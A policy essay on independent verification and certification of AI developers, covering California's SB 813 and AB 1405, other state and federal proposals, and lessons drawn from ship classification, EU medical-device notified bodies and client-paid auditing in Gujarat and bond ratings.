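California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, but by then the bill no longer contained a liability shield, according to the official text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a bill that would have protected certified developers from lawsuits and reports that it failed, whereas *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a law that California passed in September 2026.

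Lawmakers had weakened the bill's liability protection in stages. In March 2025 it offered civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that a later version offered only a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Legislators removed that presumption in January 2026. They also moved the job of designating certifiers from the Attorney General to a new state commission, and eventually to the existing Government Operations Agency. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for this kind of law, as the source of the January version.

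The final law concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), the American name for private bodies that a government has approved to assess AI systems or developers. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Applicants must explain which benchmarks and methods they propose to use. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result.

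SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Because that clause does not mention IVOs, an audit by a firm without the state's designation might count as much in court if it followed such a standard. Designation would then serve mainly as a mark of quality.

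A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. Its text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" to be registered with the same agency from 1 January 2029. A covered audit examines the controls or processes a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not assess their own work or assign to an audit anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area of the client's business during the previous twelve months. Their reports must disclose any material gaps in the evidence or access they had.

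Registering in California is easy. Applicants mainly supply information about themselves and their methods, and the state must publish a notice that it does not endorse them. But if the agency removes a firm from the registry, the firm can no longer sell these audits. Neither law gives auditors a similar power over developers.

Both laws also incorporate private standards into public rules. The agency must consider existing standards when it writes its criteria for IVOs and, where practicable, accept reports that companies obtained to satisfy similar requirements elsewhere. Registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. Licensed accountants satisfy AB 1405's independence rules if they comply with their profession's standards, including those of the AICPA. California has therefore given legal effect to rules written by an organisation that also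 offers its own certification, with AIUC, in this market.

### Other states and Congress

Kalkar and colleagues, several of whom are employed by organisations that work on AI evaluation, compared the American laws and bills as they stood in October 2026. The table combines their findings with the text of the two Californian laws.

| Law or bill | Who must undergo assessment | Who approves assessors | What the result is worth |
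|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, enacted September 2026 | Nobody, under these laws | Government Operations Agency | Relevant evidence in a lawsuit |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted May 2026 | Nobody; the scheme is a voluntary pilot | Department of Consumer Protection | "Evidentiary support" in civil cases |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No named authority | Fulfils the duty to have an audit |
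| Ohio HB 628, introduced December 2025 | Nobody | Attorney General | Kalkar and colleagues list no benefit for developers |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced July 2026 | The largest frontier developers, every six months | Department of Commerce | Verifies that the developer is mitigating catastrophic risks |

Illinois requires the auditors of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to be competent and financially independent of those developers. No authority approves these auditors, so it is unclear who would reject an unqualified one before the work began. Kalkar and colleagues describe a duty to undergo the audit but mention no rule that a developer must pass it before releasing a model. The audits could still matter abroad, because the same few developers supply customers worldwide and foreign buyers could ask to see the results.

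Connecticut has done almost the reverse. It doesn't require anyone to seek an assessment, but it may approve no more than five IVOs. If its courts came to expect a certificate from an approved IVO, the cap would become a barrier to new assessors. The scheme is still a pilot, and AI Frontiers stresses that certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study whether IVOs would be useful.

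The federal proposals would go further than California or Connecticut. Under a discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal standards centre would have licensed IVOs to audit frontier developers twice a year. The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws and protected IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would put licensing under the Department of Commerce and require the largest developers to retain IVOs, which would report to federal overseers.

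According to Kalkar and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act also asks the federal standards centre to develop frameworks and standards for evaluating AI. Until the centre published them, IVOs would presumably have considerable freedom to decide whether a developer was doing enough about catastrophic risks.

Unlike a notified body's standing within the EU, an assessor's standing in one American state does not automatically carry over to another. A developer might therefore need separate assessments for California, Connecticut and Illinois, although California's rule on accepting similar reports could reduce the duplication.

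### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control that the companies committed to. They would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team would check that the monitoring worked. An independent external auditor or evaluator would assess the controls. An independent committee of each company's board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

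The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he expected about ten people to form a committee to oversee it. According to the accord's text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" later. Even without such laws, a person suing a developer might cite the accord as evidence of what the industry considers reasonable care.

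The accord consists of one page of text and one of signatures. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who is qualified to conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, one of the firms that would gain from a rule favouring accredited assessors, but her objection is sound. A developer could hire a firm with little experience of frontier models, have it check only a few controls and still say it had an external assessor.

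The auditor's reports go to the company's own board, so a regulator or customer who wanted to rely on them would first have to persuade the company to share them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, publication is already causing tension in a related arrangement, in which Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators access similar to what employees have.

### The case for delegating regulation

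Supporters of giving private assessors legal force argue that developers understand frontier AI much better than legislators or regulators do, and that a detailed rule can be out of date before it takes effect. They therefore want the government to decide what safety outcomes it requires and let specialists work out how to check them.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, calls her version of this "regulatory markets". The government sets the required outcomes and licenses private regulators, and each developer must buy oversight from one of them. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper ways of achieving the outcomes. The government monitors their results and can withdraw a licence.

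Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has worked in the White House, favours what he calls "private governance". He compares it to bank supervision, in which examiners have a continuing relationship with the bank. Under his proposal, developers opt in and receive protection from some lawsuits in return. Fathom turned the proposal into model legislation, and the early drafts of SB 813 offered much the same terms. Hadfield's scheme is compulsory, so it can reach a reckless developer that would never volunteer. Ball's works only if the reward is large enough to attract developers, and California's legislature removed most of it.

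Shipping offers some support for delegation, since flag states rely on classification societies for inspections they could not carry out themselves. Private AI assessors could similarly work for several governments, which would help countries that cannot afford their own testing institutes. A small country might get a better assessment from an experienced foreign firm than from a new agency with few staff.

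The EU's experience gives less support to either side. Private associations were drafting its late standards, so the delay is weak evidence that official rules cannot keep up with AI. Private experts can also be slow when they have to reach agreement among many companies and countries. Several competing assessors, each with its own methods, would probably move faster. But developers could then pick the most convenient method, and most of the American schemes let them choose and pay their assessor.

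### Public power in private hands

Deciding how much risk the public should bear is a political choice, and critics of delegation object to leaving it to organisations that voters cannot remove. The objection is weaker when a private body only measures whether a product meets a limit that a legislature has set, but AI laws rarely set such limits. Ohio's bill would let each IVO choose the risks it assesses, and California asks applicants to propose their own metrics. Kalkar and colleagues argue that legislators should decide which systems need verification, and that IVOs should not decide which risks justify regulation.

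Developers can also influence these choices without owning or controlling an assessor. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies and their contractors, so the two groups may share ideas about which dangers matter. They also cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, with a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Unfair rejections by recruitment software would never reach that threshold, however many people lost jobs, so an assessment system designed around it would do little for those people.

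*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, accepts that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and add expertise, but warns that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend. If a test result is only evidence in court, an opposing lawyer can challenge it, which limits the harm from a misleading test. If the result shielded a company from liability, an injured person would be unable to challenge it that way. If a product had to pass the test before it could be sold, a misleading result could keep a safe product off the market.

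Courts have tried to limit the transfer of public power to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a telecommunications subsidy programme in which a private company helped calculate the charges, because the government agency kept control of the decisions. A voluntary scheme such as Connecticut's is unlikely to conflict with these rulings. A law that let an IVO ban a model on its own authority would be much more vulnerable to challenge, so Congress has a legal reason to leave that decision to a government department.

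Another problem is that people may have to pay to read a private standard that has legal effects. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), a case about standards for toys and other products. It ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest required access to them. The ruling makes it easier for a small AI company, or a person harmed by its product, to find out what a harmonised standard requires, but it doesn't give either of them a vote on the standard's content.

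A government that delegates assessment can still revoke a designation or rewrite the outcomes, so supporters can argue that it keeps final authority. This holds only if officials can tell when an assessor is doing poor work. Governments would delegate because they lack expertise in AI, but they would need some of that expertise to supervise the assessors. They may need less of it, because comparing several assessors' methods and records is easier than examining every model. But a government with no technical staff of its own would have to rely on the assessors' own account of their work.

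## The power to refuse or delay a certificate

A certifier can shut a seller out of a market by refusing a certificate, or by taking so long that the seller gives up. In the shipping cases below, refusals followed pressure from governments and had little to do with whether the ships were safe. Delay can happen without anyone choosing it, as when the EU's medical-device rules held up certificates for years because too few assessors were authorized.

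### Two tankers and the Iran sanctions

The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) is the only American firm among the leading classification societies. In December 2021 a campaign group, United Against Nuclear Iran, told ABS that several tankers were involved in transfers of Iranian oil, which American sanctions forbid. ABS investigated and concluded that one of them, the Elsa, had made an illicit transfer with an Iranian tanker on about 8 December. It withdrew the Elsa's class on 17 December and that of a second tanker, the Karo, on 13 January 2022.

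The Elsa flew Belize's flag and belonged to a Hong Kong company, while the Karo flew Panama's flag and had an Indian owner. According to Insurance Journal's *Two Oil Tankers Lose Safety Certification Over Claims They Violated Iran Sanctions*, ABS's website gave sanctions as the reason both ships lost certification. A private company in effect enforced American law against two foreign ships, without a court or either flag state having to act first.

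ABS had its own business to protect. American officials had warned that companies involved in sanctions breaches could lose access to the dollar financial system and have their assets seized, so a classification society that kept serving a suspect tanker risked its whole business for the fees from one ship.

### Russia's tankers

On 11 March 2022, about two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, IACS withdrew the membership of the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping. The decision needed the agreement of at least 75% of members. IACS's statement, reproduced in Maritime London's *IACS Council withdraws Russian Register’s membership of IACS* (2022), cites legal advice and sanctions in Britain, where it is legally based. The register replied the same day in *International Association of Classification Societies has taken an illegitimate decision to withdraw* (2022), saying that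 the expulsion broke IACS's charter and that IACS had never before acted in a way that put its impartiality in doubt.

Three days later ABS (2022) announced that it was withdrawing all class services from Russian vessels, assets and companies. The leading British, Norwegian and French societies also stopped serving Russian companies.

The Russian register could still certify ships, but insurers, ports and flag states prefer certificates from IACS members, so Sovcomflot, Russia's state-owned tanker company, had good reason to look for another member. It found one in India. By June 2022 the Indian Register of Shipping had certified more than 80 ships managed by a Dubai company that Sovcomflot listed as a subsidiary, according to Insurance Journal's *Russian Oil Tankers Get Their Safety Certification From India via Dubai Company*. The Indian register said it had not classed any ships that Russian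 companies owned, flagged or managed, and declined to discuss the Dubai company's parent. An IACS spokesman said the association was not involved in its members' commercial activities.

The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) expelled the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping but did nothing to stop another member from taking on the ships it had certified. Russian oil kept moving, and Russian crude's share of India's oil imports rose from about 1% in 2021 to 16.5% in May 2022.

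The Indian arrangement lasted until February 2024, when the US Treasury sanctioned Sovcomflot and 14 tankers that the Indian register had certified. In May, Verma, Saul and Stolyarov reported for Reuters that the register had withdrawn class from 12 of the 14, and that all 12 had moved to the Russian register. The Indian register did not comment, but the timing leaves little doubt that the sanctions were the reason. India had not condemned the invasion, so American pressure seems to have worked on a certifier whose own government was not asking it to refuse anyone.

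### Did exclusion stop the trade?

Exclusion made the trade more difficult but did not end it. Verma and colleagues found that most of the tankers that had lost Indian class were anchored in Russian ports or heading there, and noted that ships without an IACS member's certificate could have trouble entering some ports, including India's. Many of the ships also changed their names and flags. India Seatrade News' *Indian Class withdrawn on sanctioned Russian tankers* (2024) reports that Indian refiners appeared to stop taking oil from Russian ships after the February sanctions, then resumed in April.

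All this must have cost Sovcomflot money, since every new certifier and flag means fees, paperwork and idle time, but nobody has estimated how much of that cost came from certification. Western insurers and engine makers had also withdrawn, and the 2024 sanctions targeted the ships directly, so it is impossible to say how much the loss of class would have achieved alone.

It is also hard to say whether the ships became less safe. The Russian register was an IACS member until IACS expelled it in March 2022, and its surveyors still knew how to inspect a hull. But it no longer had to satisfy IACS's quality scheme, so the ships ended up with a domestic certifier under less outside scrutiny. The countries whose coasts the ships pass bear the risk of a spill, whether or not they support the sanctions.

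Political refusals also make certificates harder to interpret. Insurers normally take "class withdrawn" as a sign that something may be wrong with the ship. After 2022 it could equally mean that a sound ship had lost its class because its owner was Russian.

### A permit that named its certifier

The Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline, from Russia to Germany under the Baltic Sea, faced a harder problem than Sovcomflot's tankers. DNV, then called DNV GL, was to verify the pipeline against its own technical standard, but in November 2020 it stopped providing some services because of the threat of American sanctions. PISM's *Fearing U.S. Sanctions, Norwegian Firm Limits Involvement in Nord Stream 2* (2020), an analysis from a Polish foreign-policy institute, predicted that it would be hard to find another capable firm willing to risk sanctions.

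On 1 January 2021 the US Congress enacted a law that extended the threat of sanctions to companies testing, inspecting or certifying the Nord Stream 2 pipeline. DNV then stopped all its verification work and said it could not issue a certificate when the pipeline was finished. According to S&P Global Platts' *Norway-based DNV GL halts Nord Stream 2 certification work on US sanctions* (2021), Denmark's construction permit required DNV to certify the section in Danish waters. The pipeline company might therefore have needed a new permit to use another certifier, even if it found one willing to do the work.

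By naming the certifier in a permit, Denmark had helped turn a replaceable company into a chokepoint. The project would have been less exposed under a rule that accepted any competent certifier, though the sanctions would still have scared off many candidates.

The company nevertheless finished the pipeline in 2021 and filled its first string with gas. *Germany suspends Nord Stream 2 certification process, delaying operations* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2021) reports that Germany's energy regulator then suspended a separate certification, which concerned the operating company's compliance with EU energy law rather than the soundness of the pipe. Nord Stream 2 never began commercial deliveries, but a government made the decision that mattered most.

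### Too few assessors for medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires stronger clinical evidence than the older rules. Medium- and high-risk devices need a notified body's certificate before they can be sold. The notified bodies also had to obtain new designations, and few had them in time. The *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) from Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, counts only 18 designated organisations in 2020.

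Part of the bottleneck was the approval of the assessors. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025) of the medical-device rules found that designating a notified body took 1,041 days on average, or almost three years. The most recent designations were faster but still took 745 days. The two longest steps involved national authorities and the applicants, who had to correct shortcomings and show that they had done so.

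The numbers have grown a great deal since then, as surveys for the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) show:

| | Earlier | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Designated notified bodies | 18 (2020) | 52 |
| Applications received since the start | 8,120 (October 2022) | 32,898 |
| Certificates issued since the start | 1,990 (October 2022) | 18,010 |

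The gap of 15,000 between applications and certificates doesn't show how many devices are waiting, because the applications include refusals, withdrawals and requests to change existing certificates, and one application can lead to several certificates. Waiting times are a better measure of delay. Among notified bodies that had issued a certificate covering both a product and its maker's quality system, 51% said it usually took 13 to 18 months from the signing of the contract, and another 41% said it took longer.

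Manufacturers reported longer waits. In a survey covering the period to October 2025, the Austrian National Public Health Institute found that 54% of those who could answer put the wait at 19 months or more, and 42% said it took more than three months after applying to get a contract. Notified bodies complain about incomplete paperwork. Only 14 of the 52 said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. The European Commission attributes about half of the certification time to manufacturers and half to notified bodies.

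Manufacturers were far more likely to lose a year or two to delay than to have an application refused outright. Notified bodies had refused 989 applications by February 2026, about 3% of the total. The most common reason was that the device fell outside the types the body had permission to assess, followed by incomplete applications. Notified bodies cited a lack of staff or other resources only 30 times.

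Of 152 manufacturers in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey, 73 had stopped supplying at least one device to the EU since 2021. Forty-six of those 73 said that a device's revenue did not justify the cost of getting it approved again, and 37 mentioned low sales. Respondents reported a median total cost of €100,000 for a first product certificate, with half typically going to the notified body's fees. RAPS's *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment* (2026) reports on a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, which found that more than half of companies had cut their product ranges and 17% had stopped producing devices entirely.

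These figures probably overstate the effect of delay. Companies volunteered for the manufacturers' survey, and those with a grievance had more reason to reply. Cost is also a separate problem from delay, and a faster notified body might not have kept a product that sold badly on the market. The Commission lacks a reliable count of the devices on sale before the new rules, so it cannot say how many have left the market or how many patients needed them.

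The EU dealt with the shortage mainly by postponing its deadlines. High-risk devices approved under the old rules now have until December 2027 to obtain new certificates, and medium-risk ones until December 2028, if they meet certain conditions. This kept existing products in hospitals, but companies with new devices still had to wait for a certificate before they could sell them. The shortage therefore protected established products from new competitors, including any that might have been safer.

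The shortage has eased. The European Commission says that notified-body capacity for medical devices is comparable to what it was under the old rules and that manufacturers no longer see it as a main problem. According to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued* (2026), the number of certificates issued rose 45% to 16,453 in 2025, after doubling the year before.

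A manufacturer can choose from only some of the 52 notified bodies, because each may assess only certain types of device. Few can assess the most complex, such as active implants. Business is also concentrated. Team-NB found that two of its 41 members had issued more than 1,000 certificates each by the end of 2025, while 33 had issued fewer than 300.

### The case for using certifiers as enforcers

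A government that wants to stop dangerous or illegal trade has to find it first. Tens of thousands of merchant ships are in service, and many belong to companies that own one vessel and are hard to reach. There are far fewer serious classification societies, and they have surveyors, records and a reputation to protect. A government can therefore press a dozen societies much more easily than every shipowner. The Elsa's case suggests that this pressure can also work quickly, at least when someone else supplies the evidence.

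The same reasoning applies to safety. If a classification society withdraws a ship's class because the hull is corroded, it can make the ship almost unusable before a slow or indifferent flag state acts. Anyone who approves of this has to accept that certifiers will hold considerable power over owners. Supporters could imagine AI certifiers refusing a developer that hid a serious accident or left a dangerous model poorly secured. Customers in many countries would learn of the refusal, including countries with no AI regulator.

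But a certifier is useful in this way only if sellers share information with it. A developer that expects an auditor's findings to reach a hostile government will show the auditor as little as it can, which will make the assessment worse for everyone who relies on it.

### Weaponized interdependence

In their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe how states can use this kind of power against rivals. They argue that global networks, such as those for payments and internet traffic, tend to grow around a few hubs because everybody gains from connecting to the same ones. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use it, can then watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and cut rivals off (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging system for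 banks, which disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

Ship classification fits the theory fairly well, though it has several hubs instead of one. British sanctions shaped a decision by an international association because the association was legally based in Britain. American threats also reached DNV, a Norwegian company, and apparently the Indian register. Moving a certifier's headquarters to a neutral country would therefore offer limited protection if the certifier still needed dollars, American clients or Western insurers.

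The Russian case also shows a limit to the theory's more alarming implications. Russia already had a register with experienced surveyors and could move its ships to it. A smaller country might have nothing comparable, and its exporters would have little choice but to comply. Repeated use of a chokepoint also gives rival powers a reason to set up their own certifiers. If they do, there will be two sets of certificates, and neither side will trust the other's.

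The most important questions about a refusal are who decides it and why. A refusal would resemble ordinary law enforcement if it applied a rule that several countries had agreed on and the developer could contest the finding. But if one government could instruct a certifier to drop a foreign company because its own companies wanted the market, the certificate would be a trade barrier presented as a safety measure. Buyers in other countries would struggle to tell which kind of refusal had occurred, especially if the certifier gave no details.

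### Refusing an AI company

If the United States sanctioned a foreign AI developer, American certifiers would have to drop it, and many European ones would probably do the same to protect their business. For ISO/IEC 42001, the developer could turn to a certifier elsewhere, much as Sovcomflot did, but AIUC-1 has no second issuer.

For now, a refusal would do modest damage, because the customers most likely to ask for AIUC-1 are American firms, which would be unable to buy from the developer anyway. It would do more harm if buyers in countries such as Brazil or Indonesia insisted on the certificate. Those buyers would be legally free to deal with the developer, but their own purchasing rules would prevent it. They could protect themselves by accepting equivalent evidence from other assessors, an option that Denmark's pipeline permit did not include.

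The panopticon effect deserves more attention in AI than in shipping. A ship surveyor learns the condition of a hull, but an AIUC-1 auditor may examine an agent's production code, configuration and logs, and testers learn which attacks work against it. A government that could compel an assessor to hand over this information would gain commercial secrets and perhaps a way into the customers' systems. Foreign developers might avoid an American or Chinese assessor for that reason alone.

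AI software is harder to keep out of a country than a tanker. A tanker has to enter a port, where officials can check its papers, but a customer can download a model's weights and run them at home without insurance or official permission. Refusing a certificate would mainly affect sales to large organisations that check for one, and would do little to keep a dangerous model from people who do not care whether it is certified.

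### Is there a shortage of AI assessors?

There is much less evidence on AI assessors than on medical ones, and it differs by type of work. Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 do not appear to be scarce now. But if a few large buyers made the certificate compulsory, a sudden rush could create a queue, since audit teams need people who understand AI.

The pool of evaluators who can test the most capable models is small, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Illinois will need only a handful of audits a year from 2028, because few companies build such models, but the auditors will be competing with those companies for staff. Even so, a late audit would probably not keep a model off the market in Illinois.

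Under the EU's AI Act, delay could block sales of systems that need an outside assessor, namely some biometric systems and AI in products such as medical devices. If a certification body applied for designation in December 2026 and waited as long as the latest medical-device bodies did, it could start work in December 2028, about a year after the duties for biometric systems begin. The AI Act's designation procedure is simpler, so it should be faster, but nobody has yet tested it on many applicants.

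The shortage will probably affect medical AI first, because it depends on notified bodies that understand both medicine and machine learning. Medical AI also changes more often than devices such as hip implants. Of the 32,898 applications that notified bodies had received for medical devices by February 2026, 9,724 concerned changes to products or systems they had already certified. AI developers who update a model every few weeks could submit many more, unless the rules let them agree on permitted changes in advance. The AI Act allows this for changes that the provider planned and the notified body assessed at the outset.

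Politicians are unlikely to let certification delays force products off the market. When there were too few medical device assessors, the EU gave existing devices more time to get certified, and it has already postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties once. If AI assessors are scarce when those duties are due to begin, another postponement seems more likely than a mass withdrawal of products. Systems already on sale would then stay in use without the outside assessment the law was meant to require.

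## Why payment by the client weakens a certifier

Certifiers can also do harm by being too lenient. If buyers and insurers in many countries rely on the same certificate, its mistakes affect all of them, even though none of them chose the firm that issued it.

The usual suspicion is that certifiers go easy on whoever pays them. The arrangement is known as "issuer-pays", a term from the bond market, where the company or government that issues a bond pays for its credit rating. The case against it has four premises:

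1. The client chooses the certifier and pays it.
2. The certifier wants the client to come back.
3. Relying parties cannot see how well the certifier did its work.
4. Mistakes come to light rarely, or only after years.

If all four are true, a lenient certifier keeps its clients and seldom suffers for its leniency, while a strict one loses business, even if nobody takes a bribe.

### How often the premises hold

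Clients choose and pay the certifier almost everywhere. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no market in which the audited party did not hire its own auditor. AI developers likewise commission and pay for many of the outside evaluations of their models, as Kalkar and colleagues note. A practical reason for this arrangement is that the client gains the most from a certificate, and once it is public, relying parties can use it without paying.

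Some assessors began by serving the people who relied on their assessments. The marine insurers at Lloyd's drew up their register of ships for their own use. Bond ratings began in a similar way, with a book of letter grades for railroad bonds that John Moody published in 1909. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023) found in *The Value of Ratings* that investors demanded higher returns on bonds that Moody graded lower than market prices implied, although the grades had no regulatory role and mostly reflected public information.

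Repeat business matters a great deal in ship classification and ISO certification because surveys and audits recur. It matters less for a single product test, although a certifier known for leniency may attract other clients. Credit ratings give some evidence that long relationships help the client. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with longer ties to a rating agency had better ratings than similar firms but did not default less often.

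Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for those firms' bonds. So relying parties can sometimes detect poor work. A professional investor can compare ratings with prices and defaults, and a large insurer can compare ships' certificates with its claims. Someone who sees a privacy seal on a website has no such records.

The chance that a bad certificate is exposed depends on what the certifier examined. An engineer can re-measure a factory's smoke within days, but a corroded ship may sail for years before it breaks. Exposure is least likely for a management-system certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001. An accident caused by a certified company's AI doesn't prove the auditor wrong, because the auditor certified the company's management system, not the AI itself.

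### When leniency pays

A simple formula captures the certifier's temptation. Let *F* be the future fees it would lose by being strict, *p* the chance that somebody exposes its leniency, and *L* what it would lose if they did. Leniency pays when

*F* > *p* × *L*

Suppose a client is worth $10 million in future fees, and a certifier that passes it leniently faces a 5% chance that its leniency will be exposed, which would cost it $100 million. The expected loss is $5 million, so the certifier gains an expected $5 million by passing the client.

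| Case | *F* | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $10m | 5% | $100m | $5m | Yes |
| Exposure more likely | $10m | 15% | $100m | $15m | No |
| Smaller client | $2m | 5% | $100m | $5m | No |
| Exposure ten years away | $10m | 5% | about $51m today | about $2.5m | Yes |

The last row discounts the loss at 7% a year. A manager who expects to leave the firm before the loss occurs may discount it more steeply.

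In the starting example, leniency breaks even at a 10% chance of exposure. If the $100 million is all the income the certifier expects to earn and exposure would destroy it, leniency is profitable whenever the client's share of that income is greater than the chance of exposure. At a 5% chance of exposure, the certifier gains by protecting a client that supplies 10% of its income, but not one that supplies 2%. This supports the RO Code's ban on depending substantially on one commercial enterprise.

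But having many small clients does not fully protect a certifier's independence. If the certifier becomes known as strict and ten clients worth $2 million each leave, *F* is $20 million and leniency is profitable again.

The formula assumes that auditors calculate how lenient to be, but they may not. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Such an auditor would not respond much to a small change in *p* or *L*. Whether incentives change auditors' behaviour therefore needs to be tested.

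### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best test of how client payment affects auditors took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to get an annual environmental audit. Most of these plants had to hire a private firm to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to both the plant and the state regulator.

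Under the rules, audit teams needed scientific qualifications, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for false reports. Yet plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, some auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial, in 2009 and 2010, that covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 plants for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reforms had four parts:

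- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the re-checks.

Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors at these plants had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings for particles were just below the limit, a pattern that did not appear in the re-checks and that faulty equipment would be unlikely to produce.

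The reforms cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from hiring better firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than in the comparison group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' own research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limits barely rose. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also increased the 0.21 figure. Capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between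 0.11 and 0.14.

Because the researchers tested the reforms as one package, the trial can't show how much central payment achieved by itself. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. Plants that still chose their auditors, for example, could keep hiring lenient ones even if a central fund paid the bills. Higher fees without re-checks would have let auditors take the extra money and go on inventing results.

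Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonuses helped. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped just as the bonuses began, but the researchers had not randomised the timing, so something else could have caused the jump.

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was a straw man, so bad that no expensive trial was needed to show that independent auditors would do better. He added that some Indian states already used random, independent audits for small public works. His objection is a good reason not to expect 29% false passes in other industries, especially where an accreditor watches certifiers at work. But it does not account for the auditing firms that reported differently under the two systems, since their staff evidently could measure pollution accurately when they had reason to.

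In 2015, Gujarat introduced software that randomly assigns auditors to plants across the state. Plants still pay, but at a fixed price, which suggests that removing the client's choice of auditor may matter more than changing who pays. India's national audit rules of August 2025 also use random assignment, according to Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. However, a government official's findings override the auditor's if they conflict, and the rules do not require anyone to publish the audit reports.

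### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

The history of bond ratings isolates the effect of payment better than the Gujarat trial does. The rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging issuers. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds before and after S&P's switch.

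When investors paid S&P for its ratings, it rated bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P began charging bond issuers instead, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. That lowered the interest rate by around a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

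S&P's ratings rose only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees and for those of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more reason to want a better grade. This pattern points to a conflict of interest, while a rise on its own could mean that S&P had been too harsh before. The benchmark was Moody's opinion of each bond, so the comparison cannot show whether S&P's ratings were more accurate before or after the rise. The effect was also small compared with the false reports in Gujarat, perhaps because investors could watch what happened to the bonds.

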